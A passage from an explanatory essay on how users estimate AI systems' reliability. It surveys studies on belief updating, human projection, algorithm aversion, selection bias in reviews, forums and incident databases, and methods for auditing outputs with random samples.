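Participants also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. If someone's belief at the end of a task was 10 points higher, their starting belief for the next was about 3 points higher in the main analysis and about 4 in a simpler one. Part of this link could come from some people being more trusting than others on every task. But when the analysis left out participants' stated beliefs, the AI's accuracy on the previous task also predicted the next starting belief. Since the order of tasks was random, this suggests that the outcomes themselves affected later beliefs.

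Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between unrelated tasks as a mistake, but that standard is too strict. A user of an unfamiliar system doesn't know how good it is, and success on one task may be a sign of quality that helps with others. Suppose that success rates on tasks A and B vary equally across the systems a user might encounter, with a correlation of ρ. In a simple linear model, the best estimate for B after using the system only for A is

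$$m_B = \mu_B + \rho\,(m_A - \mu_A)$$

Here μ is the success rate the user expected on each task beforehand, and *m* is the user's estimate for A after using the system for it. If the correlation is 0.3, the user is exactly right to carry over to B 3 of every 10 points by which the estimate for A changed. Starting afresh on B is right only if performance on A gives no information about B.

Carry-over misleads users when they transfer the success rate from one task to another instead of how much that rate differed from what they expected. In the running example, the system fails on 1% of emails and 15% of spreadsheet formulas. A user who expected more trouble with emails can reasonably become a little more hopeful about spreadsheets, but would be badly wrong to expect 99% of formulas to work. The carry-over formula also assumes that the user knows the correlation, which few people can estimate.

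People sometimes judge one product by a bad experience with another. Biswas and colleagues cite an experiment by Richardson and colleagues in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms. If users react the same way to chatbots, a failure by an old free model could put them off a much better one.

### Easy mistakes and hard successes

People also give more weight to some outcomes than to others. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that people judge an AI as they would a person, assuming that what is hard for humans is also hard for it. They call this human projection.

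The assumption makes sense for students taking a maths test. Suppose a strong student fails 1% of easy problems and 50% of hard ones, while a weak student fails 20% and 90%. The weak student is 20 times as likely as the strong one to fail an easy problem but only 1.8 times as likely to fail a hard one, so failing an easy problem is much stronger evidence of low ability. Solving a hard problem is stronger evidence of high ability than solving an easy one, because the strong student is five times as likely as the weak one to solve a hard problem but only about 1.2 times as likely to solve an easy one.

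This reasoning fails if the tasks people find harder aren't also harder for the AI. Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 school maths problems to the 2023 version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, and to people recruited online. ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems and the people solved 67%. ChatGPT did about as well on the problems that people found hard as on those they found easy.

When 911 people estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved particular problems, they put it at around 90% for the easiest and 65% for the hardest. These estimates were too high for the easy problems and too low for the hard ones.

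Participants then saw whether ChatGPT had solved one problem and revised their estimate for another, which was always hard. Successes on hard problems distorted their beliefs more than failures on easy ones. A success raised the estimate by about 13 points more if the solved problem was one of the hardest than if it was one of the easiest. A failure lowered it by about 5 points more if the failed problem was easy. Both figures come from applying the study's average effects to the problems it used.

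More experience doesn't necessarily correct this. In another experiment, 117 people assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to either an AI or a randomly chosen human, and saw only the result of the one they picked. The AI solved 66% of both easy and hard problems, while humans solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for hard problems.

When the AI had a human name, Morgan, and a human-like logo, 34% of participants chose it for both kinds of problem, and 55% chose the best policy. When the researchers presented it as a black box, the figures were 15% and 73%. An earlier sample of 309 people also overused the AI less when it was a black box, but they did not choose the best policy more often. The researchers think those participants had misjudged which problems were hard for humans, so they told the second sample the school level of each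 set of problems. The evidence that a less human presentation leads to better decisions therefore comes mainly from the second sample, which was small.

How hard a task is for people can still be a useful guide to how hard it is for an AI. The agents METR tested failed more often on tasks that take people longer, so a user who expects an agent to have more trouble with a week's work than with an hour's is probably right. But someone who sees an AI solve an advanced maths problem can't safely conclude that it will add up a column of figures correctly.

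### Unreasonable answers to parents

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot for parents. Dewey matches each question to a stock of answers that people have checked, so a typical failure is a good answer to the wrong question. They showed 905 current or expecting parents real examples of such failures. Some saw misunderstandings a person might have made, and others saw stranger ones. A separate group of parents had rated the two kinds of answer as equally useless.

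For example, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install it is an understandable mistake, while advice on brands of baby food is bizarre. Neither answer helps the parent choose a seat. Yet parents' estimates of Dewey's performance fell 80% more after they saw bizarre failures than after they saw understandable ones, and their trust fell 75% more.

The difference also affected behaviour. When the researchers offered a choice between links to Dewey and to parenting articles, 39% of those who had seen the stranger failures chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the others. Only about six people (1.3%) in the first group and 15 (3.3%) in the second then used Dewey, so this difference is much less certain than the difference in link choice.

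The experiment shows that the kind of failure affects trust. It doesn't show whether regular users trust Dewey too little, because the parents saw only failures, all from other people's conversations. The failures that reduce trust most may also do the least harm. A parent who asks about car seats is unlikely to act on advice about baby food, but might well believe a plausible answer about the wrong model of seat.

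### Why easy mistakes did not always matter more

A newer paper, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), found much weaker signs that people punish mistakes on easy tasks. In its experiment, 577 Americans watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, and the failures were either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on more diagrams, where each success would earn them 50 cents.

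Average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. If participants had treated the observed failure rates as the true rates, their expected reward would have been 20 cents lower after five failures than after one, but their bids were only six cents lower. Participants had to write the prompts themselves, so they may have thought success depended partly on their own skill. Even so, the small drop fits the finding that people learn slowly.

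Participants bid an average of 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, their general expectations of AI fell slightly more after failures on simple diagrams. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely read or watched anything about AI bid less after the AI failed on five simple diagrams.

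The results may conflict less with those of Dreyfuss and Raux than they seem to. In the diagram experiment, the later tasks ranged from simple to complex. Someone who had learned that the tool fails on simple diagrams should bid less for those and more for complex ones, so their average bid might not change. The failures were also easy to learn from, because the diagrams appeared in order of difficulty and all the failures were at one end. In the maths experiment, participants saw only one result and had to guess the rest. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an unfamiliar pattern of strengths and weaknesses if they can see it clearly.

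### Trusting a better model with the wrong questions

A more capable model can give a cautious user worse results if its successes lead them to trust it with questions it can't answer correctly. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user correctly trusts the first model only with arithmetic, asks it 100 questions, and gets 100 right answers. Impressed by the second model, the user asks it 100 questions of each of the three kinds and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good, the user was better off with the weaker model.

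Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgments about questions from 79 tasks to find out how people make such generalisations. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another question, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they didn't, so the researchers increasingly selected pairs likely to change people's estimates. A statistical model trained on the judgments predicted a change in 46% of cases after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

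The researchers then used this model of people's beliefs to predict what users would expect from eight language models, and compared those expectations with the language models' actual answers. The score is higher when people are confident about questions a language model gets right and doubtful about those it gets wrong. The columns show scores for users who would rely on an answer only if they were at least 50%, 90% or 99% sure of it. Wrong answers count for more as the threshold rises.

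| Model | 50% sure | 90% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| Mistral Instruct 7B | 0.517 | 0.393 | 0.384 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.499 | 0.395 | 0.386 |
| StripedHyena Nous 7B | 0.495 | 0.393 | 0.384 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 was the best of the eight models for users who needed to be 50% or 90% sure, and the worst for those who needed to be 99% sure. But the reversal is small. At the 99% level, a model's score is almost the same as people's average doubt about the questions it gets wrong. The scores imply that people would give GPT-4 about a 62% chance of being right on those questions, compared with 61% for Alpaca. The scores also come from only 500 sampled pairs of questions.

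None of the eight models is newer than GPT-4, so the study can't show whether the reversal holds for current models. Vafa and colleagues also point out that people's generalisations may change as they get to know the technology. Current models make fewer obvious mistakes, which could lead people to trust them with even more questions, but users now have years of experience with AI's odd failures.

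### Expectations and first impressions

Advertising and reputation influence users' beliefs about a model before they see any of its answers. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 or from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. Participants first read an introduction to their model, which was accurate for a third of them, described a stronger model for another third, and described a weaker one for the rest. Everyone then used the model to create an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms.

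Before using the model, people given an exaggerated description of it rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for people given an overly modest one. The gap narrowed with use but didn't close. The quality of the finished work depended on which model people used, and the description had no detectable effect on it.

People raised their ratings of the model's usefulness and intelligence if it had exceeded their expectations and lowered them if it had fallen short. The quality of their work didn't detectably predict these changes. But GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated at only about 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with each other no better. Such a noisy measure could easily hide a real link. People also gave these ratings after a single session, and rating usefulness and intelligence is different from estimating how often the model fails,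 so the same people might judge its failure rate differently.

A gap that persists after some experience is not in itself irrational, as the case of the sceptic and the enthusiast showed. The participants' main mistake was believing the description, which they had no obvious reason to doubt.

Users' expectations can also change the evidence they see. On the acronym task, people given an exaggerated description of the AI sent more messages and kept them shorter, while those given a modest description wrote longer messages and worked more collaboratively. Since wording affects how well a model performs, users with different expectations might see different failure rates from the same model.

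The order in which users see successes and failures can affect their estimate of a system's reliability, although it shouldn't if the system stays the same. Two users who start with the same belief should reach the same estimate if one sees a failure followed by 49 successes and the other sees the 49 successes first. Biswas and colleagues cite research in which first impressions of an AI system affected how much people relied on it, and other work in which people gave the latest evidence too much weight. An early failure can also have a lasting influence through the hot stove effect, if the user stops before seeing the 49 successes.

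### Algorithm aversion and later findings

The best-known claim about reactions to failure is algorithm aversion, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named in 2015, before today's chatbots. They found that people often preferred a human forecaster to a more accurate algorithm, especially after seeing the algorithm make mistakes.

Later research found exceptions. *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* (Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström, 2025) reviews this work and cites a 2019 study in which Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite effect and called it algorithm appreciation. People may favour an algorithm when its competence is clear or the task seems objective. Dietvorst and colleagues themselves reported in 2018 that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly.

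Herold and colleagues also tested whether people draw different conclusions from the same record when it comes from an AI, a human or dice. They recruited 900 people and excluded the fastest and slowest, leaving 810. Each participant saw 24 sequences of eight successes and failures and decided each time whether to count on the next outcome being a success. The researchers told one group that the sequences were an AI's predictions of share prices, another that they were a person's predictions, and a third that they were dice rolls.

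| Supposed source | Extra willingness to count on success after a mostly successful record | Effect of having the successes late in the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 56 points | close to zero |
| Human | 61 points | close to zero |
| Dice | 30 points | −14 points |

The first column compares each mostly successful sequence with the one produced by swapping its successes and failures. AI and human sources did not differ significantly in a simple test, but a more detailed regression showed a somewhat stronger reaction to the human record. The second column compares sequences with the same outcomes in reverse order. Only people who thought they were watching dice clearly expected a recent run of luck to end.

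These reactions were partly backwards. In the dice group, a roll counted as a success if it beat an unknown threshold that stayed fixed for the whole sequence, so six successes in eight were good evidence that the threshold was low and that the next roll would succeed. Six correct guesses about randomly chosen shares are much weaker evidence of skill. Yet people learned more from the guesses, presumably because they attributed them to ability.

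After feedback on their own performance, participants chose whether an AI or a human would supply one last sequence. Of those who had seen AI predictions, 65% stayed with the AI in the group set up to get good results and 47% in the group set up to get bad ones. Of those who had seen human predictions, 25% and 12%, respectively, stayed with the human. The drops were similar, so the experiment provides no evidence that a bad experience makes people more likely to abandon an AI than a human. However, it tests algorithm aversion only indirectly, because the feedback was about participants' own decisions to trust the predictions.

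### Why reactions can look both too weak and too strong

Biswas and colleagues found that people react too little to an AI's successes and failures, while research on algorithm aversion suggests that they react too strongly to failures. One reason for the difference is that Biswas and colleagues compare people with Bayes' rule, while studies of algorithm aversion often compare reactions to an algorithm with reactions to a human. After a mistake, someone could lower their opinion of an algorithm by half as much as Bayes' rule implies, and their opinion of a human by only a quarter as much. They would then be underreacting to both mistakes while still judging the algorithm more harshly than the human.

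Beliefs and choices can also change by very different amounts. Suppose a user thinks an AI gets 72% of certain tasks right and that they would get 70% right themselves. If one failure lowers their estimate for the AI to 69%, they may switch from always using it to never using it. A researcher who measured beliefs would see a drop of three points, while one who measured choices would see the user stop using the AI entirely.

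A strong reaction to one failure may also be correct, because rare failures are very informative. Suppose a user expects 1% of requests to fail and is as confident in that estimate as if it came from 100 earlier requests. One failure should then change the estimate almost 100 times as much as one success. An observer who thinks successes and failures should count equally would mistake the larger change for an overreaction.

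People can learn too little about the task they are doing and infer too much about another. Suppose a user expects a system to succeed on 95% of both spreadsheet formulas and emails, when the true rates are 85% and 99%. They start with spreadsheets, and their estimate for spreadsheets should fall to 85%. If they adjust only half as much as they should, it falls to 90%. If 30% of that drop carries over to emails, their estimate for emails falls to 93.5%. The user now trusts the system too much with spreadsheets and too little with emails, and believes the two success rates differ by 3.5 points when they differ by 14.

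## What online testimonials and complaints leave out

A user can read about thousands of other people's experiences with an AI system, far more than they could have themselves. These reports can be badly misleading even if every one is true, because people don't post about a random sample of their experiences.

### How posting rates distort true reports

Suppose that a share *s* of uses succeed, and that people post about a fraction *a* of successes and a fraction *b* of failures. The share of posts that are positive is then

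$$\frac{sa}{sa+(1-s)b}$$

Suppose a system succeeds 60% of the time, and people post about 3% of its successes but only 0.5% of its failures. In 10,000 uses, that makes 180 positive posts and 20 negative ones, so 90% are positive. A second system succeeds 95% of the time, but people take its successes for granted and post about only 0.1% of them, compared with 5% of its failures. In 10,000 uses, it gets about 10 positive posts and 25 negative ones, so only 28% are positive. Someone who judged by the posts would choose the first system, which fails eight times as often.

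To estimate a system's success rate from the share of posts that are positive, readers need to know how likely people are to post about a success relative to a failure, and they rarely do. When half of the posts are positive, the success rate is 14% if people are six times as likely to post about a success as about a failure, but 98% if they are 50 times as likely to post about a failure. Reading more posts doesn't help, because this imbalance distorts a million posts as much as a hundred.

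Usually nobody knows the true success rate behind a set of posts, but academic conferences publish their acceptance rates. *Survivors, Complainers, and Borderliners* (Zhu, Yin and Zhang, 2025) compared official acceptance rates at large AI conferences with the results authors reported on Reddit and on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. Across eight comparisons, the conferences accepted an average of 30.4% of papers, but acceptances made up 62.6% of the results reported on Zhihu and 56.9% of those on Reddit. At those rates, authors were three to four times as likely to report their result if their paper was accepted as if it was rejected.

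The rejected papers that authors did report also had unusually high scores. At ICLR, one of the conferences, their average score was higher than the scores of 80% to 99% of all rejected papers, depending on the year and the website. On Reddit in 2025, the rejected papers people wrote about had a slightly higher average score than the accepted ones (6.53 against 6.45). Authors who felt cheated complained, but those with low scores mostly didn't post. A reader would therefore have overestimated the chance of acceptance and thought the decisions were more arbitrary than they were.

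### Diets and medicines

The best-measured case is medicine, where clinical trials show what happens to people who never write a review. De Barra, Eriksson and Strimling (2014), in *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation*, collected 1,359 Amazon reviews of a book on the Atkins diet, 587 of which gave both a weight change and the time it took. At about six months, 64 of 69 reviewers (93%) reported losing at least 10 kg, compared with 19 of 71 participants (27%) in a trial of the same diet.

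If everyone who bought the book had done as well as the trial participants, these figures would mean that people who lost 10 kg were about 35 times as likely to post as people who didn't. That estimate is probably too high, because buyers who gave up after a month couldn't report a six-month loss, and some reviewers may have been heavier to begin with. But the trial participants also met regularly with a dietitian, which should have helped them lose more.

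Fake reviews could also have caused the difference, but they would probably cluster around the release of new editions of the book or times when somebody paid for them. De Barra and colleagues therefore divided the reviews, which dated from 1996 to 2012, into ten groups by date. In every group, reviewers reported losing more weight than the trial predicted. The gap averaged 7.6 kg and was never less than 6.1 kg. A few bursts of fake reviews therefore can't explain the difference, although a steady supply of them still could.

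The researchers found a similar pattern in reviews of herbal and vitamin pills for women trying to conceive. They assumed the pills had little effect. Among reviewers who had used them for about one menstrual cycle, 53% reported a pregnancy, while 38% of women in a German study conceived in their first cycle. The German women should have been more likely to conceive, because the study excluded couples with fertility problems and taught participants to identify their most fertile days.

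Three experiments, each with about 100 people, tested whether such reviews affect decisions. Participants saw two diet books with three reviews each and chose which diet they would start. One book had typical Amazon reviews. The other had less enthusiastic reviews, which the researchers had edited so that the reported weight loss matched the trial results. People strongly preferred the diet with the typical reviews, even when the two sets differed only in enthusiasm. Changing only the amount of weight lost had no detectable effect. The participants weren't necessarily trying to lose weight, and people who are might pay more attention to the numbers.

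De Barra and colleagues proved that when people stay silent about poor results, a worse treatment can end up with a better reputation, so reviews may not show which treatment is best. The same could happen with AI systems. Suppose that people post about 5% of excellent results, 2% of mediocre ones and no useless ones. Systems A and B each give 500 users an excellent result, which leads to 25 enthusiastic posts per system. A gives another 500 users a mediocre result, which leads to 10 lukewarm posts. B gives another 500 users a useless result, and none of them post. B therefore has better reviews than A, even though its results are worse.

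People may be embarrassed to admit that they tried an unorthodox treatment, such as the Atkins diet or the fertility pills, and it failed. *Reporting Bias Inflates the Reputation of Medical Treatments* (De Barra, 2017) therefore examined 1,675 reviews of three conventional products. Reviewers of Benecol reported an average cholesterol drop of 45 mg/dl, compared with 14 in trials. For CholestOff, a similar product, the figures were 30 and 13. Reviewers of the weight-loss drug Orlistat also reported larger effects than the trials found. For the three products, the boost from selective reporting was three to six times as large as the drug's own benefit.

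The reviews distorted Benecol's reputation more than CholestOff's, so a reader couldn't correct for the bias by discounting every product's reviews equally. But the statistical evidence for this difference is fairly weak, and de Barra used the first three suitable products he found.

Advice from friends may have the same bias towards success. In 79 reviews, the writer mentioned telling someone else about the product or planning to, and these reviews averaged about half a star more than the rest. However, people who enjoy recommending things may be more likely to mention it in a review.

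### What carries over to AI

The formula applies unchanged to AI systems, but the bias may run in the opposite direction. De Barra suggests that people may keep quiet about a failed treatment because reporting it would mean telling others that they are still ill or that they chose badly. A chatbot's absurd mistake reflects badly on the chatbot rather than the user, and it may be funny enough to share.

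AI users also have many more outcomes to choose from than dieters do. A dieter has one result to report after six months, while the user in the running example has about 190 successes and ten failures after three months. If that user posts once, the post will probably be about the most impressive or the most ridiculous of the 200, so two people with the same record could post opposite stories that are both true.

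Unlike dieters, who can read their results off a scale, AI users miss many failures and may post about them as successes. Suppose that users of the system with a 60% success rate notice only one failure in five. They post about 3% of what they believe to be successes and 0.5% of the failures they notice. In 10,000 uses, they will write 180 posts about real successes, 96 about unnoticed failures, and four complaints. Almost 99% of the posts are then positive, and about a third of the positive ones describe failures that the user mistook for successes.

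### Why ordinary experiences go missing

Marketing researchers have long known that product reviews include too few poor-to-middling ratings. De Barra cites work on this by Anderson (1998) and by Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2006). Such ratings are probably scarce because people with strong feelings about a product have more reason to write. The table uses invented figures to show how this could produce extreme reviews from a group of mostly indifferent users.

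| Opinion of the product | Users | Share who post | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unhappy | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Unhappy | 200 | 2% | 4 |
| Indifferent | 400 | 1% | 4 |
| Happy | 200 | 2% | 4 |
| Very happy | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| All users | 1,000 | 3.2% | 32 |

Only a fifth of users feel strongly, but they write almost two-thirds of the posts. The average rating is correct in this example because the very happy and the very unhappy are equally likely to post. But someone reading the posts would think that the product either delights or infuriates people, when the most common opinion is indifference.

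### Three years of posts about ChatGPT

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) examines 137,154 posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, from December 2022 to November 2025. It treats the posts as evidence of what users thought was worth posting about, which earlier research links to novelty and strong emotion. Posts about particular uses, such as programming, became rarer over the three years, perhaps because these uses had become routine, though some of the discussion may also have moved to specialised forums.

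Requests for help also changed. In January 2023, 61% were questions about how to use ChatGPT or requests for guidance, and 17% were reports that it wasn't working as expected. By November 2025, the shares were 26% and 32%. Dai and colleagues attribute the change to users' firmer expectations of what ChatGPT should do, though someone who judged it by these requests might think it had become less reliable.

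Forum posts about a system can become much more negative as its novelty fades, even if the system stays the same. In the earlier example of a system that succeeds 95% of the time, only 28% of posts were positive, because people posted about 0.1% of its successes. If they had posted about 1% of its successes while it was new, 79% of posts would have been positive.

Complaints can also come disproportionately from one kind of user. In the week after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the forum had about 700 posts a day, up from the usual 125. Dai and colleagues classified 1,332 of that week's posts as complaints about GPT-5 or the removal of the older GPT-4o. At least 30.5% of these complaints involved emotional support or attachment to ChatGPT, although such uses made up about 2% of messages in OpenAI's data.

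That gap reflects more than posting rates. People who used ChatGPT for companionship may have lost more when GPT-4o disappeared, and Dai and colleagues take the gap as a sign of how much the change mattered to them. But someone wondering how well GPT-5 writes spreadsheet formulas would have learned little from that week's complaints. The forum's users also tend to be younger and better educated than the public, and they are more likely to be male and white.

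Posts can still reveal that a problem exists, as the complaints about Claude Code did. Dai and colleagues calculate that their monitoring method would have detected the growth in emotional use by October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged it. Posts are much less useful for measuring how common a problem is. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) explains that doing so requires data on how people use the product, and that many serious flaws are not "clickworthy" enough to attract attention.

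### Chosen demonstrations and shared blunders

A genuine demonstration may reveal little about reliability unless the person posting it says how many attempts it took. Suppose a system produces a working video game from a short description 20% of the time. Someone who makes ten independent attempts has an 89% chance of getting at least one game to show off, but a viewer who tries the same request once has an 80% chance of failing.

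Widely shared blunders can make AI systems seem less reliable than they are. If a chatbot gives a billion answers a day and one in ten million is absurd, it produces 100 absurd answers a day. People could share a new one every day for years without showing that such mistakes are common.

Resharing adds a second round of selection. In experiments De Barra cites, negative information survived better than neutral information as people passed a story from one to the next. A screenshot can also keep circulating after the company has fixed the fault. The blunders that spread may be the ones that damage trust most, since parents in the Dewey experiment lost more trust after bizarre failures than after ordinary failures that were just as useless.

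### Incident databases

Several organisations collect reports of harm involving AI, mostly from the news. Their databases are more systematic than social media, but they are also selected samples. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the filters an incident passes through before it is recorded. Somebody has to recognise that an AI system caused the harm, the information has to reach someone who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the incident has to fit the database's definition.

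Small differences at each stage multiply. If one kind of incident has a 60% chance of passing each of the four filters, 13% of such incidents will reach the database. If another has a 30% chance at each, fewer than 1% will, so the first kind will be 16 times as likely to appear.

Incidents are most likely to be reported when they are sudden, dramatic and clearly due to AI, and when the victims are vocal and speak English. A shocking answer from an American chatbot is a typical example. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that slower harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event that anyone reports. None of the 1,331 records includes a child's own account. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), only a very small fraction of the incidents covered in the media reach the AI Incident Database,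 one of the main collections, and nearly all of those come from reports in English.

Comparisons between companies are therefore unreliable. In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, OpenAI has more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. Its products may fail more often, but its huge number of users and heavy press coverage could also explain the count.

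Trends over time are just as hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that growing public interest in AI leads to more reports, while individual incidents attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. It suggests that the second effect is probably much stronger. If so, recorded incidents could stay flat while actual incidents rise.

### Why readers don't allow for what is missing

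Readers could correct for some of this by thinking about the posts they don't see, but many people fail to account for missing cases even when they know exactly how the selection works. This mistake is called selection neglect.

Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, asked people to estimate the average of six numbers, which a computer drew at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Participants saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the other numbers on the same side of 100 as their guess, adding some from the other side only if there were fewer than three. It hid the rest. Participants had to answer questions about these rules correctly before they could start.

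In one round, people who had guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100, so each was 70 on average, and the best estimate was

$$\frac{150+110+150+110+70+70}{6} = 110$$

The average answer was 119. A control group that saw a 70 in place of each hidden number averaged 110.

Over all rounds, estimates were about halfway between the correct answer and the answer that ignores the hidden numbers. This average combines two types of people, as about 60% of participants most often gave one of these two answers. Practice with feedback didn't reduce the neglect, but a short reminder to consider the hidden numbers cut it by about half. Enke concludes that for many people the hidden numbers don't come to mind.

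In *Everyday econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023) found the same mistake in people learning from one another's results. In their investment game, a project succeeded if three ten-sided dice added up to at least 22, which happens 16.5% of the time. Each investor saw only one die before deciding, and could look at past projects only if somebody had invested in them.

Past investors preferred projects with a high number. If they had invested only after seeing an eight or higher, 36% of the projects on record would have succeeded, more than twice the true rate. Participants knew the rules and could have corrected for this selection, but they were too optimistic about new projects. In a second experiment, which compared participants' choices with bets at known odds, the overwhelming majority at least partly neglected the selection. They neglected it less when the rules were simpler.

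The neglect did more harm when other investors chose well. When Barron and colleagues replaced one in three human players with a computer that made no such mistakes, the remaining naive players became even more overoptimistic. The bias disappeared when participants had the same information about past projects as the people who had invested in them.

If the same holds for AI, posts from experts may mislead beginners most, because experts know which tasks to give a system and rarely try the others. A post that shows the exact task and prompt should be less misleading than one that says only that the system worked, because readers can see how closely the task resembles their own. People in both experiments knew how the selection worked, but readers of online posts usually don't, so even those who remember that cases are missing can't tell how much to correct for them.

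### Counting from a fixed list

News about AI in mathematics is mostly about successes. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's internal models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in the field. Problems that AI tried and failed to solve seldom make the news, so readers can't tell from headlines alone what share of problems AI can now solve.

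djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, solved this by starting with the problems instead of the successes. The analysis ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and then counts how many have a solution. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four. Problems that nobody has solved stay on the list, so the count has a denominator.

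Among the top 300 problems on the list, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. These figures don't support the impression that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which are often quick to verify and easy to share.

A list works only if success doesn't affect what is on it. A celebrated proof leads to many new papers that mention the problem, so a ranking based on mentions should count only those from before the proof. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a note by METR, suggests using lists that mathematicians drew up long ago, such as Hilbert's problems, though it calls this measure crude.

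The 32 in 100 figure still leaves out failed attempts, so it isn't a success rate per attempt. If AI systems had tried each of the 100 problems 100 times and succeeded once on each of the 32, only 0.32% of attempts would have worked. Famous problems also attract more effort than obscure ones, so the share solved could be lower further down the list.

OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026 contained results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000, so the model got a result on about 9% of them, or about 6% if only full solutions count. Someone who read only the published papers would see hundreds of successes and none of the roughly 3,600 problems without a result. OpenAI has since withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. It published the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of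 the results.

Left to Solve, a website that invites people to set their AI agents to work on 57,410 open problems, has a "Graveyard" page that lists every attempt contributors have handed back and why it failed. Even this record is incomplete if some contributors give up without reporting it.

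## How to estimate reliability better than experience alone

Using a system more reduces only the error due to chance. Missed failures, unsuitable averages, updates and dropped tasks each need their own remedy. A user can apply most of them in a few hours, but some require the developer's data.

### Checking a random sample

To correct for failures they don't notice, a user can pick some outputs at random and check them thoroughly, including those that look fine. Suppose the user in the running example draws 60 of their 200 outputs at random and finds three wrong. The estimated failure rate is 3/60, or 5%. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small counts, gives the range around it:

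$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With *p̂* = 0.05, *n* = 60 and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the range is about 1.7% to 13.7%. Finding the same share of errors in 240 checks (12 errors) would narrow it to between 2.9% and 8.5%. Both ranges are wide, but they contain the true 5%. The user who made 2,000 requests and noticed one failure in five got a range of 0.6% to 1.5%, which excludes the true rate. So 60 careful checks can give a more accurate estimate than years of casual use.

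The sample has to be random because outputs that look suspicious fail more often than the rest. In Crayton (2026), *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, an automatic scorer flagged chatbot answers that made unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists, and an AI model reviewed the flags. The reviewer rejected 32% of the flags in a sample loaded with difficult cases, but 13% in a balanced sample. A loaded sample is good for finding faults, but it can't give their overall rate.

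A user can still check suspicious outputs more often, provided they weight the results. Say that 160 of the 200 outputs looked fine and 40 looked doubtful, and the user checks 30 from each group. One of the first 30 is wrong and six of the second. Simply adding them up gives 7/60, or 12%. Weighting each group by its share of all outputs gives

$$0.8 \times \frac{1}{30} + 0.2 \times \frac{6}{30} = 0.067$$

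or about 7%.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of weighting on exam questions with known answers in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*. They grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence and simulated thousands of random audits. The model's true accuracy was 80.5%. With 200 checked answers, the estimate was typically off by 2.5 percentage points when larger groups got proportionally more checks, and by 4.6 points when every group got the same number. A plain random sample of 200 would typically be off by about 2.8 points, so grouping helps slightly with proportional checks but increases the error with equal ones. The method doesn't require the model's confidence to be well calibrated.

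Asking a second AI model to do the checking is tempting, but it rarely saves human work. The second model also makes mistakes, and people have to measure its error rates before they can correct for them. If it accepts a share *s* of right answers and a share *α* of wrong ones, and accepts a share *q* overall, the true reliability is

$$\frac{q-\alpha}{s-\alpha}$$

Suppose a checker accepts 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. If it accepts 92.25% of a system's answers, the system is 95% reliable. But small errors in measuring the checker's two acceptance rates can shift this result considerably, especially when the rates are close together. Choi and colleagues compared 56 pairings of a model and a checker on each of two benchmarks. Even under ideal assumptions, the checker reduced the number of human judgments needed in only six pairings on one benchmark and none on the other. Claude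 Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet using it would have taken four times as many human judgments as checking the answers directly.

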